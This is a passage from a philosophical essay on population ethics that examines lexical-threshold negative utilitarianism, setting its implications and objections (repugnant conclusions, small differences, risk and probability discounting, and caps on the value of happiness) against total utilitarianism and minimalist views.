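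He suggests that the lives of broiler chickens, of which American farms produced nearly 9 billion in 2007, may also be close to zero in value. Many people would put them much lower. One study found that about 28 percent of the birds had some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter. If the outweighing premise is true, enough such lives would make the world bad overall, however good human lives are, though the premise doesn't set a number. If it is false, the best human lives might make the world good no matter how many barely bad animal lives there are.

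### What the alternatives imply

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding objects that Mogensen repeatedly mentions the "disturbing implications" of LTNU but doesn't describe the implications of rejecting it that way. He also points out that LTNU ranks tortured lives only against good lives, so it implies nothing about how torture compares with murder, rights violations or other bads. To avoid status quo bias, Vinding would start from a world with nobody in it and ask whether to create both the happy people and the victim. He adds that the child in Omelas is far from the worst case, so a defender of LTNU could set the threshold well beyond that child's misery.

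Vinding is right that we need to compare the unwelcome implications on both sides. Total utilitarians have to accept the two repugnant conclusions and also the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better population containing as many terrible lives as we like and enough lives that are barely worth living.

Using the earlier figures, and counting a barely good life as a thousandth of an excellent one, we can compare two worlds. The first has 10^28 excellent lives and no suffering, for a total of 10^28. The second has 10^20 tortured lives, worth −10^29 in total, and 1.2 × 10^32 barely good lives, worth 1.2 × 10^29. Its total is 2 × 10^28, so a total utilitarian thinks it is twice as good as the first. If a life can be barely good because its great bliss slightly exceeds its great agony, then everyone in the second world could endure years of torture.

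Spears and Budolfson (2018), in *Why the repugnant conclusion is inescapable*, prove that all the leading theories of population ethics imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and that a wider range of theories implies an extended version of it. They conclude that repugnance shouldn't be decisive against any of these theories. *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021) explains that some theories only seem to avoid repugnant conclusions because the usual definitions exclude cases where part of the population is unaffected.

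Average utilitarianism is an example. Suppose 1,000 people already exist at level −10. Adding ten people at level 100 raises the average to about −8.9, but adding 10,000 people at level 1 raises it to zero. An average utilitarian would therefore prefer to add the 10,000 people whose lives are barely good.

LTNU avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion when the terrible lives are past the threshold, because no number of barely good lives can compensate for them. But it doesn't avoid a version in which the terrible lives fall just short of the threshold. On the pair model, happiness can offset those lives, so a world with 10^20 of them and enough barely good lives would be better than a world with 10^28 excellent lives and no suffering. A defender of LTNU who rejects total utilitarianism because of the Very Repugnant Conclusion needs to explain why this version is acceptable.

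Minimalist views avoid both versions. They hold that the only positive value is reducing something bad, such as suffering, so barely good lives can't make up for anything. However, a minimalist who holds that enough mild suffering is worse than any amount of torture must still accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and must also agree to add any number of tortured lives if doing so slightly reduces the suffering of enough other people. Giving torture lexical priority over mild suffering avoids this, but it brings back the problem of suffering just short of the threshold.

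Defenders of minimalism say that their conclusions are less repugnant because the torture at least prevents other suffering. This does differ from creating torture for the sake of pleasure that nobody was missing. But how much the difference matters depends on whether creating a happy life is good in itself. Total utilitarians who think it is will also find the loss of so many excellent lives repugnant.

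### Small hells and perfect bliss

A common objection to minimalism compares a near-perfect paradise with a small hell. The paradise contains a vast number of extremely happy people who each have one slight bad experience. The hell contains far fewer people, all with the worst possible lives. If slight bad experiences add up without limit, a minimalist has to prefer the hell once the paradise is large enough.

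The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* replies that this is a good reason to reject unlimited adding up. It also warns against imagining the slight bad as a pinprick amid bliss, because someone can feel a pinprick and still feel wonderful overall. If suffering means feeling bad overall, each person in the paradise must briefly drop from bliss to a state worse than neutral, so the paradise contains a vast number of moments of real, though slight, suffering. The preference for hell is still hard to believe, and the essay itself calls it unacceptably implausible. Someone who accepts LTNU can prefer the paradise, since none of its suffering passes the threshold.

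The essay then turns the objection against total utilitarians. In its example, everyone in a utopia enjoys 100 units of pleasure at all times, except for one brief moment at 99. Would it be good to create a hell if that raised the moment to 100?

Suppose the utopia has 10^28 people who each live for eighty years, and the hell has a million people whose lives each count as minus a billion. The hell then adds up to −10^15. If the moment at 99 lasts a quarter of a second, removing it is worth about a trillionth of an excellent life to each person, for a total of 10^16. A total utilitarian should therefore create the hell. Someone who gives suffering a large but finite weight would refuse in this case, but would accept if the utopia were large enough.

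In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that many objections to negative utilitarianism apply equally to classical utilitarianism, so he looks for one that doesn't. His main example compares an outcome where everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick with one where one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain. If there are enough people, a negative utilitarian who simply adds up pain must choose the torture, because the pinpricks add up to more pain. Gustafsson argues that the bliss is better by practically any plausible standard. It is more equal, it contains less torture, the worst-off person is better off, and everyone would strongly prefer it.

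LTNU gives the right answer here, because no number of pinpricks is worse than the torture. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, Vinding argues that classical utilitarianism faces a worse example. In one outcome, everyone has a century without pleasure or pain. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, and everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, the tiny pleasures outweigh the one uncompensated century of torture, so a classical utilitarian must choose the second outcome.

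Gustafsson considers a similar example, with tiny pains and pleasures instead of fifty years of each, and replies that readers may be imagining the pleasures as too weak. If the pleasures match the pains in intensity, they should make up for them. Vinding answers that this assumes what is in dispute. The reply also doesn't address the person who endures a century of torture so that others can have a tiny extra pleasure. Vinding's example is therefore a fair match for Gustafsson's, though people who think intense pleasure can offset equally intense torture will find everyone else's fate less terrible than Vinding does.

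Someone who accepts LTNU rejects the second outcome because of that one person. On Mogensen's whole-life version, however, the fifty years of torture in each of the other lives may not count as threshold suffering. If pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes, and cancel out when they are equally intense, each of these lives is slightly better than neutral. Without the one person whose life contains only torture, a defender of that version might have to prefer a world where everyone is tortured for fifty years.

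Gustafsson gives a separate example about lexical views. In one outcome, everyone has a century of pure bliss, after which one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. If severe pain has lexical priority, the second outcome is better, however many people there are.

This case is a serious problem for accounts that apply a threshold to single moments of pain. Mogensen's whole-life account avoids it, because a brief severe pain doesn't push a life with a century of bliss past the threshold. But the problem with Claim 2 returns when the case is restated with whole lives: LTNU implies that a world where every life falls just short of the threshold is better than one with a single life just past it and excellent lives for everyone else.

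Vinding replies that almost every theory of value has an abrupt boundary somewhere. For a classical utilitarian, for example, one barely perceptible pain is worse than any number of neutral experiences. The comparison is weak because neutral experiences add nothing however many there are, whereas everyone in Gustafsson's second outcome suffers for a century. Vinding also replies that lexical priority can come in degrees, so that no sharp boundary separates severe from less severe pain. A defender must still explain how a series of small differences could make torture worse than any amount of mild pain.

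## Objections from small differences and small probabilities

Wherever a lexical threshold lies, some suffering just past it will be barely worse than some suffering just short of it. Yet no amount of happiness can offset the slightly worse suffering, even though enough could offset the milder suffering. Critics argue that such a small difference in severity can't matter that much.

Suppose the suffering from a burn passes the threshold when the metal causing it reaches 60 degrees Celsius, with the person, the patch of skin and the length of contact held fixed. In one future, someone is burned by metal at 59.99 degrees, and enough other people flourish to make up for it. In another, the metal is at 60 degrees and there is a trillion times as much flourishing. LTNU ranks the first future higher, even if the extra flourishing in the second comes from sparing billions of people severe suffering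 just short of the threshold and giving full lives to billions more who would otherwise have died young.

This is harder to accept than the earlier case, in which two trillion people lost happy lives so that one person's torture could end an hour sooner. An hour of torture is terrible in itself, whereas the person with the burn might not notice a difference of a hundredth of a degree.

Duration raises a similar problem. Suppose an hour-long cluster headache passes the threshold and a five-minute one doesn't. Preventing one hour-long attack then takes priority over preventing a million five-minute attacks, which add up to more than nine years of the same pain.

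On the rising curve, the happiness needed to offset suffering grows without limit near the threshold. Its defenders can object that for any suffering happiness can offset, there is slightly worse suffering it can also offset. If the threshold is level 5, another level always lies between 5 and any level below it. This is true, but critics only need two levels that are very close together. On the formula used earlier, about five million excellent lives offset suffering at level 4.999999, but no number offsets suffering at level 5, which is hard to believe when the levels differ so little.

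A defender could also say that a small change in the metal, or in the nerves, produces an enormous change in how the burn feels. The threshold would then depend on a claim about experience that has little evidence behind it. After discussing cases like these, one defender of the curve came closer to thinking that happiness can offset even torture. This person tentatively accepts that the objection more or less disproves the threshold if tiny changes in nerve activity produce only tiny changes in feeling, but is unsure whether they do. This change of mind doesn't affect the separate point that one can add up welfare without assuming that happiness offsets everything.

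### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* turns the problem into a general argument that applies to any view on which no number of barely bad lives is worse than a large enough number of awful ones. Given separability, transitivity and completeness, LTNU is such a view, as the argument from Claim 1 to Claim 2 showed.

An eighty-year life of unrelieved torture would become barely bad if mild boredom replaced the torture one second at a time, over about 2.5 billion steps. At each step, it may seem that for any number of the worse lives, some larger number of the slightly better lives would be worse. For example, a thousand lives with one second less of torture might be worse than one full life of it, and a million lives with two seconds less might be worse than those thousand. If this holds at every step, then by transitivity some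 vast number of lives of mild boredom would together be worse than one life of torture. Someone who accepts LTNU has to deny this conclusion, and so has to hold that at some step, no number of the slightly better lives would be worse than a certain number of the worse ones.

Thornley shows that, given separability, the break must be severe. At that step, no number of the slightly better lives is worse than one of the slightly worse lives, although the two kinds of life differ by only one second.

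Completeness then forces the unwelcome conclusion that one life with the extra second is worse than any number of lives without it. Without completeness, one can say instead that a large number of the slightly better lives would be neither better nor worse than the one slightly worse life. But this incompleteness is unusual. Thornley contrasts it with a choice between two job contracts, one for 40 hours a week and the other for 39 hours and 59 minutes. At equal pay, the longer job is worse. A raise might make it hard to compare with the shorter one, and a larger raise would make it clearly better. In the series of lives, adding more people can make the comparison unclear, but adding still more never settles it. Handfield and Rabinowicz proved in 2018 that lexical views without completeness have this feature, and they found no precedent for it among the usual examples of incomparable goods.

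Defenders of a threshold have three main replies, and each gives up something different.

### An abrupt break

Klocksiem accepts a sharp boundary between discomfort and genuine pain. Someone else could put the same kind of boundary where suffering becomes unbearable.

Vinding suggests that a new brain circuit switches on at the boundary. If so, the break can be abrupt even though suffering increases gradually, because the first activity in that circuit introduces a small amount of a new kind of badness. Vinding adds that mild discomfort feels less like unbearable suffering than like a neutral state, so a boundary between discomfort and unbearable suffering is at least as plausible as the boundary at neutral that most theories already accept.

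That comparison supports a difference in kind between two states that are far apart, but it is weaker evidence for one between neighbouring states, which may feel almost the same. If a second circuit switched on at the threshold, researchers could look for it, but they would still need a moral argument for giving its activity priority over everything else.

Thornley answers that calling the two lives very different in value only hides the difficulty, since they are still nearly identical in every other respect. Someone who accepts the break therefore has to accept that one second of pain, or a hundredth of a degree, can matter more than any benefit to any number of people below the threshold.

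However, Thornley also finds a sharp break in total utilitarianism. If we add pain one second at a time to a long, turbulent life whose joys just outweigh its miseries, the miseries will eventually just outweigh the joys. One life from just before that point is better than any number of lives from just after it, because adding good lives improves the world and adding bad ones makes it worse. Giving up completeness doesn't help much here either, because it implies that for any wonderful population and any terrible one, some third population is neither worse than the wonderful one nor better than the terrible one. Thornley concludes that the problem of small differences gives us little reason to prefer views on which enough of any good outweighs any bad.

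This is a good reply to anyone who objects to sharp boundaries as such, but it doesn't answer the objection about the burn. If the extra second of pain lowers a life from half a unit above zero to half a unit below, a total utilitarian counts that as a loss of one unit, which a gain of two units for anyone else outweighs. Bad lives add up to a great loss only in great numbers. On LTNU, a tiny worsening for one person can be a loss that nothing outweighs.

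### A vague threshold

Knutsson and others have suggested that the threshold is vague. Perhaps nobody can say which second of pain makes suffering too great to be compensated, just as nobody can say which grain turns a collection of sand into a heap.

In Vinding's version, which draws on Knutsson, lexical priority comes in degrees. The degree could grow by a factor of ten at each step, starting from one part in 10^100, rather than rising by equal steps as in the earlier example. After a hundred steps, extreme suffering would have complete priority over the mildest suffering in the series, while the priority between neighbours would be far too small to notice. Vinding says these degrees may measure either how true it is that one state has priority over another or how plausible someone finds it.

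On the reading about truth, whether a vague boundary avoids the objection depends on the logic used. The usual logic says that every claim is either true or false, or at least that "it is true or it is false" always holds. Thornley points out that under this logic, a vague boundary still leaves an infinite gap between some pair of nearly identical lives, though it is unclear which pair. Handfield and Rabinowicz think this is still hard to believe. Knutsson avoids this result by using a logic with many degrees of truth, but transitivity and completeness can then each mean several things, and a defender has to choose which meanings to use.

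The reading about plausibility has a different problem. Suppose someone is one part in 10^100 confident that a burn at 60 degrees has priority over one at 59.99. If they treat this confidence like any other probability, they face a tiny chance of making a trade that no gain could justify. On the pair model, even that chance outranks any amount of happiness. They need some other rule for acting on such low confidence, and the suggestion that priority comes in degrees doesn't supply one.

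The comparison with heaps may also be a poor one. Derek Parfit dismissed it because each step in the puzzle about heaps supposedly makes no difference, whereas each step in an argument about value supposedly makes things better. Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, thinks Parfit was too quick, because one can rewrite the argument about value to closely resemble a heap puzzle. But Pummer still rejects the comparison, arguing that we can't respond to questions about which outcome is better in the relaxed way we can respond to many heap puzzles.

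It does no harm to leave open whether a few hundred grains are a heap, since we can still count the grains and describe their arrangement. But if it is unclear whether the burn is beyond compensation, it is also unclear whether a future with that burn and 10^28 excellent lives is better than nothing. A defender can reasonably say that some moral questions have no clear answer, but LTNU still gives no guidance for a range of suffering where someone has to decide how much happiness to give up.

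### Priority that builds up

Perhaps no single step crosses the threshold because crossing it takes several units of extreme suffering, as on the weak reading of Mayerfeld.

In 2015, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that such a view doesn't require an abrupt break between neighbours. Vinding restates their result for bads. One bad has strong priority over another if a single instance of it is worse than any number of the other, and weak priority if some number of instances is. If the ordering of bads is complete and transitive, and one bad is worse than another and has weak but not strong priority over it, then there is a finite series of increasingly bad items in which the last has strong priority over the first, but none has strong priority over the one just before it.

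Vinding's example of such a series has four items. Let the milder bad be one second of a stubbed toe and the worse one be a second of torture, and suppose that three seconds of torture are worse than any amount of toe-stubbing. The series is:

1. one toe stub
2. one second of torture
3. two seconds of torture
4. three seconds of torture

Suppose, for example, that each second of torture counts as 10 and each additional toe stub adds less than the one before, so that *n* stubs together count as 25*n*/(*n* + 99). One stub counts as 0.25, and the total for stubs can never reach 25. It takes 67 stubs to be worse than one second of torture and 397 to be worse than two. No number of stubs is worse than three seconds of torture, which count as 30.

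Enough of each item in the series is worse than the next. Enough toe stubs are worse than one second of torture, three separate seconds are worse than a two-second item, and two of the two-second items are worse than a three-second one. Yet no number of toe stubs is worse than the last item. Working back down the series to toe stubs fails because it takes four seconds of torture to be worse than three, and no number of stubs is worse than four seconds.

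This answers the claim that lexical priority always requires an abrupt break between neighbours, but it requires giving up separability. If 67 toe stubs are worse than one second of torture, separability lets us repeat the comparison three times and conclude that 201 toe stubs are worse than three seconds of torture. Mogensen used the same reasoning to get from several tortured lives to one, and Thornley uses it to show that weak priority always becomes strong priority when separability and transitivity hold.

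The example shows where separability fails. Suppose a thousand people stubbed their toes in the Bronze Age. Their stubs count as about 22.75, and 67 new ones add only about 0.13. Preventing one second of torture would matter far more than preventing the 67 new stubs, although the stubs would matter more if nobody had ever stubbed a toe before. Vinding suggests that each new stub could count the same when compared with other stubs, and count for less only when compared with something worse. This makes the levelling off look less arbitrary, but the choice between preventing 67 stubs and preventing a second of torture would still depend on how many toes people stubbed in the Bronze Age.

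A defender could require all three seconds to happen to the same person. Separability between people can then hold, but the sharp break returns, because three seconds of torture for one person would be worse than two seconds each for any number of people. The break also returns if the threshold depends on several torments at once, another of Vinding's examples. Someone suffering three torments would then have priority over any number of people suffering two.

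If the build-up happens across people instead, a single victim may not be enough to put a future beyond compensation. A defender who takes this view also cannot use Mogensen's argument for LTNU, because that argument depends on separability.

### Every act carries some risk

The objections so far assume that we know what will happen. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what a lexical priority requires when we don't. He discusses views such as an absolute ban on punishing the innocent, but his argument also applies to a threshold for suffering. If no benefit can make up for threshold suffering, how large a chance of causing it may someone accept for a benefit?

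Defenders of a lexical threshold could refuse to accept any risk of extreme suffering for the sake of lesser goods, as the pair model requires. But nearly every act has some chance of contributing to extreme suffering. Someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream would first have to work out which flavour brought less expected extreme suffering, counting everyone involved in producing and delivering it. Taste would matter only if the two amounts were exactly equal. Huemer thinks results like this make such theories absurdly demanding.

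They could apply the priority only when threshold suffering is certain. Since almost nothing is certain, the priority would then almost never apply.

Defenders of a lexical threshold could instead set a limit on risk, so that benefits can justify only risks below it. Suppose the limit is 1 percent, and two policies each carry an independent 0.9 percent chance of causing threshold suffering. Each would do enormous good whether or not the other was adopted, so each is permissible. Together, they carry a chance of about 1.8 percent, so adopting both is wrong. Huemer finds it hard to believe that two acts could each be right whatever happens with the other, yet wrong together.

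Suppose the limit applies to a whole series of acts, and each operation in a hospital has a one in 100,000 chance of causing threshold suffering. After about a thousand operations, the total chance would reach 1 percent and the hospital would have to close. If other hospitals' operations counted too, it might have to close much sooner. If they didn't, splitting the hospital in two could make an otherwise unacceptable number of operations acceptable.

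Another suggestion is to limit the risk to each individual. Huemer objects with an example in which the limit is a 10 percent risk of torture for any one person. The rule forbids an act with a 10.1 percent chance of leading to one particular person's torture. But it allows someone to torture a million people by choosing one of ten groups of that size at random, because each person's risk is then only 10 percent.

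### Accepting the smallest risks

Some defenders of LTNU accept that any chance of threshold suffering, however small, takes priority. They argue that a gamble is good only if the same bargain would be good on a larger scale. If a one in ten billion chance of lifelong torture, together with one certain life of bliss, were good overall, then by their reasoning multiplying everything by ten billion would also give a good bargain, in which certain lifelong torture comes with ten billion lives of bliss. They reject this larger bargain, so they reject the gamble too.

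If ten billion people each took the gamble independently, there would be one victim on average and a 63 percent chance of at least one. Someone who approves of each gamble but condemns that result needs to explain what changes as the gambles add up. But the argument assumes that we should value gambles by their average outcomes, which many people who find the ice cream example absurd will doubt.

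A more practical reply is that nobody can tell whether choosing chocolate or vanilla leads to more torture. If our evidence supports only a range of estimates, perhaps neither flavour counts as safer, and we can choose by taste. Happiness would then matter in many ordinary choices, though it still could not offset a known increase in the risk of extreme suffering.

But treating unclear comparisons as ties can make our preferences circular. Suppose we can't tell from our evidence whether option A is safer than B, or whether B is safer than C, but we can tell that A is safer than C. If B would bring more happiness than A, and C more than B, we should prefer B to A and C to B. Yet we should also prefer A to C, because A is safer. To avoid such circles, we have to leave some choices undecided, even when one option would clearly make people happier.

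In *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), Chad Lee-Stronach argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. One of his proposals is about which possibilities we may ignore.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The natural way to avoid worrying about ice cream is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Many people do this when they cross a quiet road, and several philosophers defend it as a general policy. But Barrington (2022) proves in *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion* that anyone who ignores small probabilities and also gives great lives lexical priority over mediocre ones must sometimes prefer near-certain hell to near-certain heaven.

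The proof adapts easily to suffering. Suppose we ignore possibilities with a probability below one in a million, and then choose the option with the lower remaining chance of threshold suffering. The table describes two options for the same large group of people.

| Possibility | Hell option | Heaven option |
|---|---|---|
| A million possibilities, each slightly less likely than one in a million, totalling 99.9 percent | Everyone endures lifelong torture | Everyone has a life of bliss |
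| One possibility with a probability of exactly one in a million | Everyone suffers just short of the threshold | One person suffers just past the threshold, and everyone else is in bliss |
| One remaining possibility, with a probability of about 0.1 percent | Everyone suffers just short of the threshold | Everyone has a life of bliss |

We ignore every possibility in the first row because each one is too unlikely by itself. Only one of the remaining possibilities includes threshold suffering, and only if we choose the heaven option. So under the rule we should choose the hell option, which has a 99.9 percent probability of leading to torture for everyone.

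One might object that the million possibilities in the first row are a single possibility, in which everyone endures torture. Barrington answers by making each one slightly different, so that nobody can treat them as the same outcome. Lee-Stronach would set the cutoff relative to the most likely possibility instead of at a fixed number. Barrington replies that we can divide the unlikely possibilities into even less likely ones until each falls below the new cutoff, without changing their total probability.

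It would be more sensible to add up all the chances of threshold suffering and ignore them only if the total is tiny. Barrington agrees that such a rule would avoid his result, and says someone could perhaps work out a plausible version. But for a defender of LTNU, the rule would bring back Huemer's problem of two acts that each fall below the limit but exceed it together. Ignoring small *differences* in probability doesn't work either, because Barrington shows that enough small differences can add up to a large one, which leads to the same kind of circle as before. His proof therefore rules out the simplest way to combine discounting with a threshold, but not every way of discounting small risks.

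### Small steps in probability

Someone who believes in an abrupt break can deny that any series of small steps leads from mild suffering to torture. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, restates the problem without such a series. Even if torture is vastly worse than anything else, the chance of torture can rise by small steps.

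Thornley's example is a person who may fall from a life with only minor harms to one with a debilitating harm. In the case of LTNU, the worse life is one of torture. The key premise is that some increase in this person's risk is so small that enough benefits to other people could make up for it, whatever the risk was before. The increase might be one in 10^100, and the benefits might consist of raising many people from barely good lives to excellent ones. To show how small this increase is, Thornley imagines a coin with that chance of landing heads. If someone had flipped it a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would still be below one in 10^73.

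Suppose that a million improved lives make up for each increase.

1. Begin with no risk of torture for this person, and 10^106 other people whose lives are barely good.
2. Raise the risk by one part in 10^100 and give a million of the others excellent lives. By the premise, the result is at least as good.
3. Repeat this until the risk reaches 100 percent, which takes 10^100 steps. By then, all 10^106 of the others have excellent lives.
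4. By transitivity, this result is at least as good as the beginning, although the person now faces certain torture.

LTNU implies the opposite, so its defenders have to reject the premise or transitivity. The earlier replies don't help. An abrupt break makes no difference, because the gap between the two lives can be as wide as we like. A vague boundary doesn't block the argument either, since we can choose a life clearly past it. And if the threshold depends on several victims, we can raise the risk that all of them endure torture together.

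The argument also makes the objection about the burn harder to resist. Suppose the metal is at 59.99 degrees, and a policy would add a 1 in 10^100 chance that it is at 60 degrees instead, while bringing a trillion times as much flourishing. Someone who accepts LTNU and takes every risk seriously has to oppose the policy. They can't justify this by the importance of the difference in heat, which the person might not notice, or by its likelihood, which is tiny.

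The defenders' argument about ten billion gambles is nearly the reverse of Thornley's. They start from the conviction that no amount of bliss makes up for certain torture, and conclude that no amount makes up for a tiny risk of it. Thornley starts from the conviction that some benefit does make up for the tiny risk, and concludes that some benefit would also make up for certain torture. Anyone who accepts the connection between the two cases has to give up one of these convictions. Both are hard to test by intuition, because people tend to treat one chance in 10^100 as no chance at all, and nobody can picture 10^106 people.

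Defenders of the threshold might lose very little by giving it up at this point, since a large enough finite weight can still make every possible future with a victim worse than no future at all. If a life of torture is as bad as 10^106 excellent lives are good, a million excellent lives make up for a one in 10^100 risk of torture, as Thornley's premise requires. But if there is room for only 10^50 excellent lives, as in the earlier example, nothing could make up for a risk of one victim greater than one in 10^56. Huemer recommends finite weights because we can multiply them by probabilities. With a weight this large, though, the ice cream problem would remain, since almost any difference in risk we could estimate would still matter more than the taste.

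## Whether a little torture makes a vast flourishing future bad overall

The running case has a single victim, but a real future of that size would probably have more. The table therefore shows how each view's conclusion changes as the number of victims rises. It compares no future at all with three futures of 10^28 people, which have one victim, ten billion victims (one person in 10^18) and 10^18 victims (one person in ten billion). Everyone else has an excellent life.

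As before, an excellent life counts as 1 and a life of torture as minus a billion. The last three rows show views that cap value. On these views, each further happy life adds less than the one before, and no number of them can add more than a trillion.

| View | One victim | Ten billion victims | 10^18 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Better than none | Better | Better |
| Suffering weighted a thousandfold | Better | Better | Worse |
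| LTNU, threshold of one life | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| LTNU, threshold of ten billion lives | Can be better, but only without separability | Worse | Worse |
| Lexical total utilitarianism | Better | Better | Better |
| Happiness capped, suffering uncapped | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Both capped alike and counted separately | Better | Barely better | Barely better |
| Suffering subtracted from happiness before the cap applies | Better | Better | Better |

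If suffering counts *w* times as much as it otherwise would, where *w* is finite, the future is worse than none when *w* times the number of victims exceeds 10^19. The weight would have to be above 10^19 for one victim, above a billion for ten billion victims, and above ten for 10^18 victims. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts his own weight on bads such as suffering at roughly four to ten, after allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. At those weights, the suffering of 10^18 victims would cancel between 40 and 100 percent of the happiness. Someone with a weight of ten would agree with someone who accepts LTNU that the future with 10^18 victims is not better than none, but they would disagree about the future with one victim.

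Lexical total utilitarians agree with total utilitarians throughout the table because they put both the excellence and the torture in the important part of wellbeing, which they add up the same way total utilitarians do.

Separability rules out the compromise of setting the threshold at ten billion victims so that happiness could still make up for one. If 10^28 excellent lives and one victim were at least as good as nobody existing, ten billion such groups would be too, but the threshold implies that no amount of happiness makes up for ten billion victims. Mogensen reaches the same result about a single victim in a footnote, also without assuming completeness. A defender of the higher threshold therefore has to reject separability and let the value of adding a group depend on who else exists.

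### How small the risk would have to be

Suppose each of 10^28 people has the same independent probability *p* of living a tortured life. The chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^(10^28), which is very close to e^(−*p* × 10^28). For an even chance of no victims, *p* must be about 7 in 10^29, and for a 99 percent chance, about 1 in 10^30.

Human history gives no reason to expect a rate that low. If only one of the hundred billion people who have lived had a life past the threshold, the same rate would produce 10^17 victims among 10^28 people. The rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 10^17 for there to be an even chance of no victims.

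Defenders can raise the threshold, as the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests. This lowers the rate at which lives cross it, but we can't tell from the historical record whether the rate would be low enough. Suppose none of the hundred billion people who have lived so far crossed the higher threshold. If the true rate were 3 in 10^11, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases, so the record doesn't firmly rule that rate out. Yet at that rate there would be 3 × 10^17 victims in the future. To be confident that there will be none, we would need some reason to think that such a life is close to impossible.

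The risk must be even smaller if a single second of agony can pass the threshold. 10^28 lives of eighty years contain about 2.5 × 10^37 seconds, so the risk per second would have to be about 3 in 10^38 for an even chance of avoiding such agony altogether.

With a threshold of ten billion lives, the expected number of victims stays below the threshold only if each person's risk is below 1 in 10^18. If the risks are independent and each is 1.001 in 10^18, the expected number is ten million above the threshold, while chance typically moves the total by only about a hundred thousand. The future is then almost certain to pass the threshold, whereas at a risk of 0.999 in 10^18 it is almost certain not to.

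In practice the risks would not be independent, because many victims of torture suffer under the same regime or institution. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a future government tortures a trillion people for life, and otherwise nobody has such a life. Each person's risk is then 1 in 10^19. A future without victims has a probability of 99.9 percent here, but it would be practically impossible if risks of that size were independent. The expected number of victims is a billion in both cases, so someone who ranks gambles by the pair model treats them as equally bad. Someone with a threshold of ten billion victims might disagree, because independent risks would almost certainly keep the total below the threshold, whereas the government has a one in a thousand chance of torturing a hundred times that many people.

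The figure of 10^28 is an average over very different futures. Newberry calculated it using the assumptions of an extremely cautious reader, who rules out settling the galaxy, gives settlement of the Solar System one chance in 10,000, and expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to support digital people. This reader is almost sure that humanity will stay on Earth, in which case Newberry estimates at least 10^14 future lives.

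In a future of 10^14 lives, an even chance of no victims still requires each person's risk to be tiny, about 7 in 10^15. Ten billion victims, however, would be one person in 10,000. Although Mogensen is right that ten billion is small compared with 10^28, it isn't small compared with 10^14, and a civilisation that stayed on Earth could have many victims without reaching it. The higher threshold therefore matters in the future that the cautious reader thinks most likely, but makes very little difference in the unlikely one that supplies almost all of the 10^28.

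### Ranking futures by their victims

If one life of extreme suffering is enough to make a future worse than none, nearly every vast future is worse than none. That fact is little help in comparing vast futures with each other, so the comparison depends on the number of victims in each.

On the marginal veto, as on the pair model, a future with a thousand victims is better than one with 1,001, however few excellent lives the first has. This is because adding excellent lives to the thousand victims doesn't make things worse, whereas adding another victim always does.

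LTNU then ranks a larger future below a smaller one with the same rate of torture. If one person in a hundred billion is a victim, a future of 10^14 lives has a thousand victims and a future of 10^28 lives has 10^17. The larger future ranks lower even though everyone in both futures faces the same risk and the larger one has 10^14 times as many excellent lives. It would avoid ranking lower only if its rate of torture were 10^14 times smaller.

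A defender might instead compare futures by the proportion of victims, which would make the two futures equal on torture. But then adding both victims and happy people could improve a future, if enough happy people were added to lower the proportion, and that would contradict the marginal veto. Someone who accepts only the evaluative veto doesn't have to rank futures by their victims, but needs another principle to explain why a future with one victim is better than an otherwise identical future with 10^17.

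### Caps on the value of happiness

Someone can also conclude that happiness cannot make up for a large amount of torture without giving torture any special status. Suppose *x* excellent lives together have a value of

C × *x* / (*x* + C),

where C is the cap. With a cap of a trillion, one excellent life counts as almost exactly 1, a trillion count as half a trillion, and no number of them reaches a trillion. Suffering has no cap. A thousand tortured lives then add up to minus a trillion, so no amount of happiness can outweigh them. If the cap were 10^19 instead, it would take ten billion tortured lives. A cap on happiness is therefore one way to get the ten-billion threshold while giving up separability.

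But this threshold depends on the total amount of suffering, whatever its kind. A quadrillion barely bad lives, each with a value of minus a thousandth, would be as impossible to outweigh as a thousand tortured ones. On the pair model, by contrast, enough happiness could outweigh any number of barely bad lives.

Derek Parfit thought that capping only the value of happiness led to what he called the Absurd Conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek explain in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that his target was a view that limits the value of people who live at the same time but not the value of successive generations. He imagined an enormous population in which one person in ten billion has a life not worth living and almost everyone else has an excellent one. On that view, the outcome is very bad if they all live in the same century, but very good if the same number of people, with the same quality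 of life, live over ten billion centuries.

Treating time and space alike removes that difference but leaves a similar problem. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that a population could still turn from very good to very bad merely because more groups exactly like it came into existence. For example, suppose there are *n* planets, each with ten billion people, one of whom is tortured. With the cap at a trillion, their combined value is

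10^12 × *n* / (*n* + 100) − 10^9 × *n*.

One planet has a value of about 8.9 billion. The total value rises until there are about 216 planets and then falls. With more than 900 planets, it is negative, even though life on each planet is just as good as on the first.

LTNU has no such reversal if the threshold is one life, but only because even the first planet is then worse than nothing. If the threshold is ten billion lives, the reversal comes at the ten-billionth planet.

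Capping suffering the same way as happiness would also prevent the reversal. But Parfit (2016) argues in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* that the existence of more wretched people could never matter less because there were already so many. He preferred to remove the cap on happiness, so that every life worth living adds value that doesn't diminish. As Beard and Kaczmarek note, this makes it harder to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and avoiding it is one reason to adopt a capped view.

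### How easily a future falls short of the best

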